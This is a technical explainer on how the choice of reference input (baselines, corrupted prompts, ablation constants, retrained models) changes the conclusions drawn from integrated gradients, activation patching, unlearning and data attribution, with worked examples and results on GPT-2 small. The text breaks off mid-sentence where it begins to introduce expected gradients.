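# How the choice of reference input shapes conclusions in feature attribution, activation patching, unlearning and data attribution

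## What it means to remove information from a model

To find out why a machine learning model produced an output, researchers often remove something, run the model again, and attribute any change to what they removed. Feature attribution removes parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Activation patching removes internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. Data attribution removes a training example. Machine unlearning is related, but it aims to change a model by undoing the effect of a body of training data, for instance because someone has asked a company to delete their records.

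Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, traced the practice of explaining a model by removing information to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases agree in every circumstance but one and their outcomes differ, the method attributes the difference to that circumstance. They fitted 26 existing explanation methods to this pattern and found that three decisions define each one: how it removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results as a score. The first decision is not as neutral as the word "removal" suggests.

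### Removal as replacement

A neural network needs a value for every input. A model built for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels expects 10,000 numbers and cannot run on 9,999, and no number means "absent". Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and an analyst wants to know how much one applicant's income affected the score. Setting the income to 0 describes an applicant with no income, and setting it to the average describes a typical applicant. Neither value represents an applicant whose income is unknown. Language models can run on shorter prompts, but deleting a word moves every later word up one place and leaves a different sentence, which the model processes like any other input.

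As Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put it, most models need all their feature values, so anyone who removes one has to adopt a convention. They write the convention as an average. Let $x_S$ be the features that the analyst keeps, and let the other features, $x_{\bar S}$, take values from some distribution $q$. The model's output on the partial input is then

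$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{\bar S} \sim q}\left[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\right].$$

The formula describes a single fixed replacement if $q$ puts all its weight on one value, and an average over many replacements if $q$ is broader. Because the replacement depends on $q$, "without income" is undefined until someone chooses $q$.

Whatever stands in for the removed thing is the *reference*. It can be an input, an activation, a dataset or an entire model. *Missingness* is the state that a reference should represent, in which the feature's information is absent. With these two words the common form of the four methods is short:

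$$\text{effect} = \text{output in the actual case} - \text{output in the reference case}.$$

| Method | What it removes | Actual case | Reference case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (a form of feature attribution) | Input features | The input at hand | A chosen baseline input |
| Activation patching | An internal activation | The activation from the original prompt | The activation from an altered prompt |
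| Data attribution | One training example | A model trained on all the data | A model trained on all but that example |
| Unlearning | A body of training data | A model trained on all the data | A model trained from scratch on the rest |

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that attribution to features, to training data and to internal components should be treated as one problem, because methods in all three fields use perturbations, gradients or linear approximations. However, the output being measured may be the score of an image class, the gap between the scores of two words, or the loss on a test example, and a large effect on one of these can be a small effect on another. Unlearning also has a different goal, since attribution methods report the difference from the reference, while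 an unlearning algorithm should reduce it to zero.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient can be a badly misleading measure of how much a feature matters, although it is the obvious one to use. It is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, although only $x$ could have raised the output to 1.

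Their remedy, *integrated gradients* (IG), adds up gradients along a whole path. The path starts at a *baseline*, a reference input $x'$, and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. Feature $i$ receives the credit

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ grows from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the actual case. The integral averages the gradient along this path, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half and the feature changes by 2, so the credit is 1, as it should be.

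The method has a property called *completeness*:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

The credits sum exactly to the difference between the two outputs. By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum of the terms inside the integrals, one for each feature. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding the integrals therefore gives the total change. In practice, a computer approximates each integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and recommended checking that the credits add up to the difference in outputs.

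Completeness also takes the common form, with the effect divided among the features. It holds for any baseline $x'$, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) states.

 The article (*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*) treats the baseline as a setting that the user must choose.

Other axioms do not determine the baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two features that play identical roles and have equal values. Later work found further sets of axioms that lead to the same formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that each of these proofs fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs also take the baseline as given, so they address only how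 to divide the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline among the features.

### Activation patching

Activation patching makes the comparison inside the network. Its standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, identifies an indirect object. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the natural next word is "John", the name that has appeared only once. The task suits experiments because the answer is a single word and the sentence follows a template. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it for those reasons.

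The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "John" minus its raw score for "Mary". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type, and the model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

The original sentence is the *clean* prompt. To make a *corrupted* prompt, the experimenter replaces the names with three unrelated ones: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the apple to". The grammar survives, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out one person as the recipient. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

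1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run brings "John" back, the component carried information that the answer depends on. To put the result on a common scale, Zhang and Nanda divide the recovered logit difference by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

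$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run 0 and the patched run 1.4. The patch has then restored 40% of the behaviour.

The experiment also works in the other direction. The experimenter saves activations from the corrupted prompt, inserts one into a clean run, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Both versions measure how the output differs between the component's clean and corrupted values, but the rest of the network runs on the corrupted prompt when restoring a clean activation and on the clean prompt when inserting a corrupted one.

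Whether an experiment corrupts parts of a clean run or restores parts of a corrupted one can decide which components it finds. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe a hypothetical component C that works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so the experiment finds both. Restoring only A in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still wrong. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, but corrupting either does no harm because the other still supplies the signal. Corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient, and neither result implies the other. The second arrangement occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found "backup" components in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name only when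 the usual ones are disabled.

A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. A component that only signals that a name should come next will have much the same activation for Mary and John as for Alice, Bob and Carol. Swapping these activations changes little, even if the model relies heavily on the component. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore partly determines the result.

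Patching is close to *ablation*, in which the experimenter replaces an activation in order to disable it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, treat patching as one type of ablation and write the operation as

$$M(x \mid do(a = \tilde a)),$$

meaning the output of model $M$ on input $x$ when the experimenter forces activation $a$ to the value $\tilde a$. The replacement $\tilde a$ might be zero, an average, or a value from another prompt. The notation is useful because it leaves no way to write an ablation without saying what went in.

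The same experiment can be run on reward models, which have a direct role in safety training. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input, so the training data already contain both inputs.

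### Training without the data

Training examples can be literally deleted, because a training procedure can run on a smaller dataset without anything replacing them. But the original model has already learned from those examples, so measuring the effect of removing them requires comparing that model with a second one trained without them.

In unlearning, the *forget set* $F$ is the part of the training data $D$ whose influence the developer wants to remove. The *retain set* is everything else, $R = D \setminus F$. The *retain-only model* is the one that results from training from scratch on the retain set:

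$$\Theta_R \sim \mathrm{Train}(R).$$

The symbol $\sim$ is there because training is random. Different starting weights and a different order of examples produce slightly different models, so the reference is a distribution over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact when it produces the same distribution of models as retraining on $R$ would. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be close by some stated measure. Whether this is the right target for every demand to make a model "forget" is disputed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a retain-only model may still answer questions about the forget set correctly, because it can generalise from the data that remain. An unlearned model that matches this reference should therefore answer them too.

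Data attribution usually shrinks the forget set to one example. The *leave-one-out effect* of a training example $z$ is the change in the model's output when a researcher deletes $z$ and retrains. Write $\hat\theta$ for the parameters learned from all $n$ examples, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for those learned without $z$, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of error. The effect on a test example is

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}).$$

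A negative value means that training on $z$ reduced the error. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a related score for memorisation, which is the probability that a model gives an example its training label when the example was in the training set, minus the same probability when it was not. For example, a photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score because a model can learn that label by training on the picture but is unlikely to predict it otherwise.

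Retraining once for every example is far too slow for most models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, revived a shortcut from statistics. Instead of deleting $z$, they calculate what would happen if its weight in training changed by a tiny amount $\epsilon$. The *influence function* gives the resulting change in the parameters:

$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

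The gradient on the right is the direction in which $z$ pushes the parameters. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it records how strongly the rest of the data resist a push in each direction. Deleting $z$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the leave-one-out effect is approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

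Even in a toy model, deleting a training example differs from setting it to zero, and the influence function only approximates deletion. The model here is a single number, fitted by least squares to the data 1, 2 and 6, so it learns their mean, 3. Without the 6 it would learn 1.5, so the leave-one-out effect on its prediction is 1.5. The influence function estimates this effect as 1, because it extrapolates linearly from a small change in the example's weight. With a thousand examples, the two figures would differ by only a tenth of a percent. Replacing the 6 with a 0 gives a mean of 1 and an effect of 2.

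The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Koh and Liang found that the functions closely matched actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, where the assumption holds. The assumption fails for neural networks, whose parameters are rarely exactly at a minimum, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The original influence functions perform poorly on these networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that in neural networks, influence functions often miss the leave-one-out effect but approximate the effect of adjusting an example's weight while holding the model near its existing parameters and predictions. The reference is therefore the present model, slightly adjusted, rather than a model that never trained on the example. Luo, Wang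 and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, apply the same formula to language models, replacing the test loss with a measure of behaviour, such as the tendency to decline unanswerable questions.

### One function, three baselines

A function of two variables is enough to show how much the reference can matter when nothing else changes. Let $f = x_1 x_2$, and let the input be $(2, 3)$, so the output is 6. For example, two machines that each run for three hours do six machine-hours of work. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and with respect to $x_2$ it is $x_1$.

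With the baseline $(0, 0)$, the path runs through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The two credits are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3.$$

With the baseline $(2, 0)$, the first feature never moves, and the path is $(2, 3\alpha)$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\, d\alpha = 6.$$

With the baseline $(1, 1)$, the path is $(1 + \alpha, 1 + 2\alpha)$:

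$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1\int_0^1 (1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 2\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 3.$$

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The arithmetic is correct and completeness holds in every row, but the attributions differ because each is the answer to a different question. When the reference is an empty workshop, machines and hours contribute equally. When it is the same two machines standing idle, the hours account for everything. When it is one machine running for one hour, there are only five extra machine-hours to explain, and the longer running time accounts for three of them and the extra machine for two.

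Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline at which the output is close to zero. This rules out $(1, 1)$ here but cannot separate $(0, 0)$ from $(2, 0)$, since the output is exactly zero at both. They also ask that the baseline convey a complete absence of signal, but that depends on what the input numbers represent, which the function alone does not determine.

There are four main views of what the reference should be. The first is that it should carry no information, as is supposed to be true of a black image or a vector of zeros. The second is that it should come from ordinary data, so that the model never processes something unlike what it normally receives. The third is that it should match the actual case in everything except the property under study. The fourth, which is the leading view for training data, is that it should be a training run without the data in question,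 along with the model that run would have produced.

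## The case for a reference that carries no information

An analyst can measure what a part contributes by comparing the actual case with one in which the part contributes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this idea to ordinary judgements of blame, where people who blame something for an outcome have in mind what would have happened without it. On this view, a reference with content of its own distorts the measurement. If an experimenter replaces "Paris" with "Rome", the change in output depends on both words, and only an empty reference would isolate the effect of "Paris".

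Integrated gradients has its roots in economics. Its formula matches the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to divide the cost of a project among its participants. That method compares each participant's demand with a demand of zero, which means the participant is absent. A model's input has no ready-made equivalent of zero demand, so the analyst has to find or build one.

### Neutral predictions and black images

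A baseline with an output near zero is useful because, by completeness, the credits then add up to roughly the output for the input being explained. A reader can therefore treat them as shares of the prediction and ignore the baseline. But a near-zero output is not enough to make a baseline suitable, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with an example. An attacker can make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope so that a network's score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If the altered photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the credits would contain traces of the altered photograph.

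This is why they also require the reference to carry no signal. They used a black image for photographs and retinal scans, and set every atom and bond feature to zero for molecules. They accept that random noise contains no objects either, but prefer black partly because it can show edges more cleanly.

With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no credit, however strongly the prediction depends on them. This is because the credit for pixel $i$ contains the factor $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and the baseline, which is zero when both are black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this in a picture of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal get no credit. The article also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's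 prediction of high risk.

A black baseline gives black pixels no credit, which is appropriate only if black means that a feature is missing, but on a killer whale black is the colour of the animal. Another colour would have the same problem. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) observes that any constant baseline makes its own pixel value unimportant. A black image is also not necessarily neutral for the network. According to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), black images and uniform noise are both outliers for most pretrained models.

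Other baselines avoid the blind spot but carry some information about the image. One sets each pixel to the value farthest from its own, so no pixel can match the baseline, but the object's outline is plainly visible in it. Another is a blurred copy of the image. Blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so this baseline tends to give more attribution to fine detail than to smooth areas.

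### Uninformative to whom?

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that the word "uninformative" has three meanings. An input can be uninformative to a person, relative to a dataset, or to the model. A black image looks empty to a person, but for a classifier that sorts black images from white ones it is decisive evidence. Since the explanation concerns the model, Tan looks for the input that leaves the model most uncertain:

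$$x' = \arg\max_x H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big).$$

The softmax function turns the model's scores into probabilities, and $H$ is their entropy, which is highest when every class is equally likely. We can search for the input that maximizes $H$ by gradient ascent, then use it as the baseline for all of the model's predictions.

Tan tested the idea on artificial tables in which only some columns determined the label, so the right explanation was known in advance. A small network learned the rule perfectly. Among baselines that gave every feature the same value, those close to the network's point of greatest uncertainty produced the most accurate attributions. Classifiers of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. In two networks that were most uncertain far from zero, the best baseline was also away from zero, though not at exactly the same value. The evidence from digits is weaker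 because nobody knows which pixels those networks use, so Tan had to approximate the right explanation by combining the results of several explanation methods.

Requiring maximum entropy also doesn't rule out a problem much like that of the doctored microscope. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes, and its log-odds for the first are $x_1 - x_2$, so $x_1$ is evidence for that class and $x_2$ is evidence against it. Let the input be $(3, 1)$. The baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(5, 5)$ both give even odds, and therefore maximum entropy.

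| Baseline | Log-odds at the baseline | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | −2 | 4 |

The credits add up to 2 in both rows, but their signs are reversed. An even prediction can result from no evidence or from strong evidence on both sides, and the entropy of the output is the same in both cases. *Best of both worlds* (2021) treats maximum entropy as one of six ways to define an uninformative baseline, alongside zeros, ones, noise, the average image and the median image.

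*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) defines "no information" as a uniform prediction rather than a single empty input. The method starts from the actual image, changes it in small steps meant to bring the model's prediction close to uniform, and adds up gradients along the way. Across six image classifiers, it did best on a score that compares the sizes of the attributions with their effects, and was competitive on other tests. However, the final image depends on the starting image and may still contain the original object. Martino and Tschiatschek also allow for other reference predictions, such as a tie between two classes.

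Feature attribution can be done without a baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) scores each word of a prompt by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect a chosen aspect of a language model's prediction. Two of its three scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons. But like plain gradients, such scores can be zero for a feature that produced the whole output. The benchmarks also removed words to check the scores, so the evaluation still required a choice of reference.

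### A learned state for "nothing here"

Language models turn each token, a word or word fragment, into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. For these models, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline of all zeros, though they knew it is not a valid input because no word has that embedding. They chose it because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so an embedding of exactly zero represents a complete lack of importance.

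That argument is harder to apply to GPT-2 and similar models, which add a position vector to each word's embedding and rescale the sum before the first layer uses it. Setting the embedding to zero leaves the position vector, and rescaling restores it to normal length. The network therefore receives a full-strength input that it never received in training and has not learned to treat as a missing word.

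The padding token's embedding is untrained in most language models, although the token looks like a better candidate because developers use it to fill empty space when they process texts of different lengths together. The training code hides padding from the other positions and leaves it out of the loss, so its embedding keeps its initial value. If an analyst puts padding in the middle of a sentence and lets the model process it, the response depends on that arbitrary value.

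Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the problem has to be fixed during training. Ordinary next-word prediction doesn't train a model to handle missing tokens. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, is trained to fill them in. For each training text, the procedure draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a special mask token with probability $t$, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens. Over many texts, the model processes everything from intact passages to completely masked ones, and the embedding of the mask token comes to represent a position whose content is unknown.

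The contribution of token $i$ to a predicted word $y$ is then

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's raw score for $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the same text with token $i$ masked. The definition would fit any language model. What training adds is a sound basis for interpreting the second term.

The mask is probably the best reference available for missing text, but it indicates that a word stood there, and training rewards the model for working out which one. If a passage identifies a city by both its name and its most famous tower, masking either clue may change little, because the other is enough to identify the city. A low score therefore means that a token added little to the rest of the text, but the model may still have used it.

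The approach also has drawbacks. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss in capability therefore looks modest, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking because Steerling-8B has other unusual features. The approach also doesn't help anyone who needs to audit an existing model, since they cannot retroactively train it this way.

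### Zero ablation

The simplest counterpart of a black image inside a network is *zero ablation*, which sets a component's output to zero. There is a good argument for it in transformers, the design used for most language models. Each component adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a component set to zero adds nothing. If an engineer plans to delete the component to save computation, zero ablation has the same effect on the rest of the network as the deletion will.

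However, setting a component's output to zero can still convey information to the next layer. Suppose the output always lies between 4 and 6, and the next layer subtracts 5 before using it. The layer normally works with values from −1 to 1, but zero ablation gives it −5, far outside that range. The network could be rewritten so that the component produces values from −1 to 1 and the next layer subtracts nothing. Every prediction would stay the same, but zero ablation would now give the layer 0, the middle of its normal range. The component's measured importance therefore depends on an arbitrary choice about how the network is written.

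Integrated gradients has the same weakness. Tan repeated an earlier test that shifts every pixel value by a constant and adjusts the network's first layer to compensate. The attributions changed under a baseline fixed at zero but not under a black baseline, because the value for black shifted with the other pixel values.

Researchers still use zero ablation, though they recognise the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used it for its main experiments, but described zero as an arbitrary value to the model and repeated the experiments with average activations. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a language model that had learned "off-by-one addition", where every sum is one too high, from examples in its prompt. Disabling a set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, restored ordinary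 addition in every case. The result was the same with zeros, averages and values tailored to each prompt. Crude replacements may be good enough when a few components are responsible for an entire behaviour.

Training could also make zero meaningful, as it does for the mask token. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training, so later layers learn to work with missing values. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, saw two drawbacks to this option. Retraining with dropout produces a different model from the one under study, and it encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to locate a behaviour in any of them.

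### The best constant

Li and Janson proposed to keep the model as it is and search for the replacement value that does the least damage. They begin with a question: how well could the model have performed a task without this component? The task is a set of prompts, such as sentences with an indirect object. They measure performance by how closely the ablated model's predictions match those of the full model, so a perfect match gives a loss of zero even where the full model is wrong. The average loss after ablation is the *ablation loss gap*:

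$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X \mid do(a = \tilde a)),\, M(X)\big)\right].$$

Here $X$ is a random prompt from the task, $\tilde a$ is the replacement activation, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

The replacement should carry no information about the prompt. Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement $\tilde a$ is statistically independent of the prompt $X$. Zero, an average activation, and the activation from a randomly chosen prompt all qualify. Adding noise to the original activation does not qualify, because some of the original remains. Using the activation from a matching prompt with different names does not qualify either, because the two prompts share most of their words.

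Total ablations all remove the same information, but they can do different amounts of damage. Li and Janson distinguish two causes of this damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information the model needed. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information. This may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations and produce behaviour that never occurred in training.

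In their example, a model has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. It gives the first input the probabilities (1, 0) and the second (0, 1). If the component's information is removed, the sensible output is (0.5, 0.5), and the resulting loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, measures what the component contributed. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite and no longer measures that contribution.

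*Optimal ablation* keeps spoofing as small as a total ablation can. It replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss on the task:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(X \mid do(a)),\, M(X)\big)\right].$$

The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap takes three steps. First, let $g(a)$ be the average loss over the task's prompts when the replacement is the constant $a$. By definition, $g(a^*)$ is the smallest value of $g$. Second, take any total ablation, which may draw its replacement at random. Because the draw is independent of the prompt, knowing that it produced the value $a$ does not change the distribution of prompts, so the average loss in those cases is $g(a)$. Third, the gap for the whole method is the average of $g$ over its draws, and an average cannot be smaller than the minimum:

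$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a}\left[g(\tilde a)\right] \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The second step relies on the replacement being independent of the prompt. A replacement that depended on the prompt could do better than $a^*$ by passing on some of the information that the ablation should remove.

A simple example shows the appeal of optimal ablation. Suppose a component's activation is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and later layers use only its square. The square is always 1, so it carries no information about the prompt. Zero ablation changes the square to 0, which may wreck the output. Mean ablation does the same, because the average activation is also 0. Any damage from these two methods comes from spoofing. Optimal ablation sets the activation to 1 or −1, which leaves the square unchanged, so the measured gap is zero.

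Nobody can solve for $a^*$ directly in a real network, so Li and Janson start from the component's average activation and adjust it by gradient descent, fitting separate constants for different positions in the prompt. If someone shifts the component's range and compensates elsewhere in the network, the constant shifts with it, so the change doesn't affect the result.

### Results on GPT-2

In 2024 Li and Janson compared six kinds of ablation on the 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. The table shows the optimal gap relative to each of the others for the median component. It also shows how well each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes its replacements from prompts with different names.

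| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

For a typical component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation could be avoided without giving the model any more information about the prompt. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. The correlations support them only if counterfactual ablation is a good standard, and the last column shows that optimal and counterfactual ablation don't fully agree. The two methods give similar gaps for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation. A minority of components must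 therefore have large effects under counterfactual ablation and much smaller ones under optimal ablation. Either the counterfactual values mislead the model for those components, or the fitted constants hide part of their importance.

Optimal ablation also changed the assessment of circuits. When Li and Janson kept 1,000 connections and ablated the rest, the best circuit's gap was 32% lower with optimal ablation than with counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than with resampled activations. They also compared the best circuits with one that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% smaller than the manual circuit's. Under the other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and gaps 84–85% smaller. This favours optimal ablation, assuming the manual circuit does contain the important parts.

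Li and Janson also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. The established technique, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and measures how far restoring a few layers at a time brings back "Paris". Li and Janson replaced the noise with a fitted constant. Recovery then peaked at 42.6% of the lost probability, when attention layers 30 to 34 were restored at the last word, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The fitting chose constants that made recovery as large as possible, which may explain part of the higher peak but cannot explain the lower values in the middle layers. The noise had probably left some of the subject intact there.

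### Does a small gap mean a small role?

The proof establishes that optimal ablation measures what it is defined to measure. People who ablate a component often want to know what the component does when the model runs normally, and this can differ in several ways from what optimal ablation measures.

The best constant carries no information about how the experimenter's chosen prompts differ, but it can still carry information that they all need. If a component produces the same large activation on every prompt, and the model fails without it, the best constant is that activation and the gap is zero. A constant can likewise preserve the signal that a name comes next, which patching between two indirect-object prompts also misses. With a broader set of prompts, that signal would have to vary, and no constant could replace it.

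The gap also depends on how common each input is. In the model with two inputs, the gap was 0.69 when both were equally common. If one of them makes up 99% of the prompts, the best constant leads the model to assign high probability to the corresponding answer, and the gap falls to about 0.06, even though the component still determines every answer. The lower figure is correct as a measure of average performance, but it could mislead someone looking for a component that matters only in rare and dangerous cases.

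Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found a related problem with rare errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 indirect-object sentences. The manual circuit reproduced practically all of the model's correct choices but only 10.0% of its errors when the attention heads outside the circuit were optimally ablated. It reproduced 15.2% of the errors with average activations and 40.6% with resampled ones, though resampling also lost some of the correct choices. On a task about completing Python documentation, however, the manual circuit reproduced more errors with optimal ablation than with either alternative.

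The missing errors came from computations outside the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of attention head and word position, this time with average activations elsewhere, the share of errors reproduced on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The omitted heads therefore influenced the model's choices, but good average performance had hidden this. Averaging performance is as much at fault as the fitted constant.

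The interpretation also depends on which loss the constant minimises. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses optimal ablation to find circuits but fits the constants to the language-modelling loss on the task's data, whereas Li and Janson measure the loss against the full model's predictions. Constants fitted to the task's data can correct the model's mistakes, which makes the ablated model a worse guide to the original.

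Li and Janson acknowledge that their method may activate mechanisms that the model does not normally use. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small on the same task that Li and Janson used to test their method, which weakens this argument. With backups, the best performance without a component can be high even though the model normally relies on that component.

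*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers a different account of such compensation. One head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, so weakening the prediction also weakens the suppression, and the behaviour partly survives without any backup component switching on. A single ablation cannot distinguish these explanations because it tests only one size of disturbance, or "dose", so the study varied the dose. In one case, a later neuron's responses to three doses predicted its responses to others, which fits a steady counteracting effect better than a backup that switches on. Optimal ablation, by contrast, tests only the one value at which the model performs best.

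## The case for references drawn from ordinary data

A doctor who is missing a patient's blood sugar result considers the range of levels that patients usually have, rather than assuming that the level is zero or exactly average. Researchers can treat a model's missing information the same way, by filling the gap with many values from ordinary data and averaging the results.

Training shapes a model's behaviour only on the kind of input it was trained on. Its response to a black photograph or a zeroed activation may be arbitrary, and comparing the actual case with an arbitrary response reveals little. A reference drawn from ordinary data compares the actual case with the model's usual behaviour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds that supervised learning already assumes that training data and new data come from the same distribution, so drawing missing values from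 that distribution needs no new assumption.

### Expected gradients

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* applied this idea to integrated gradients. Its method, *expected gradients*, replaces the single baseline with a reference distribution $D$, usually the training data, and averages the credits:

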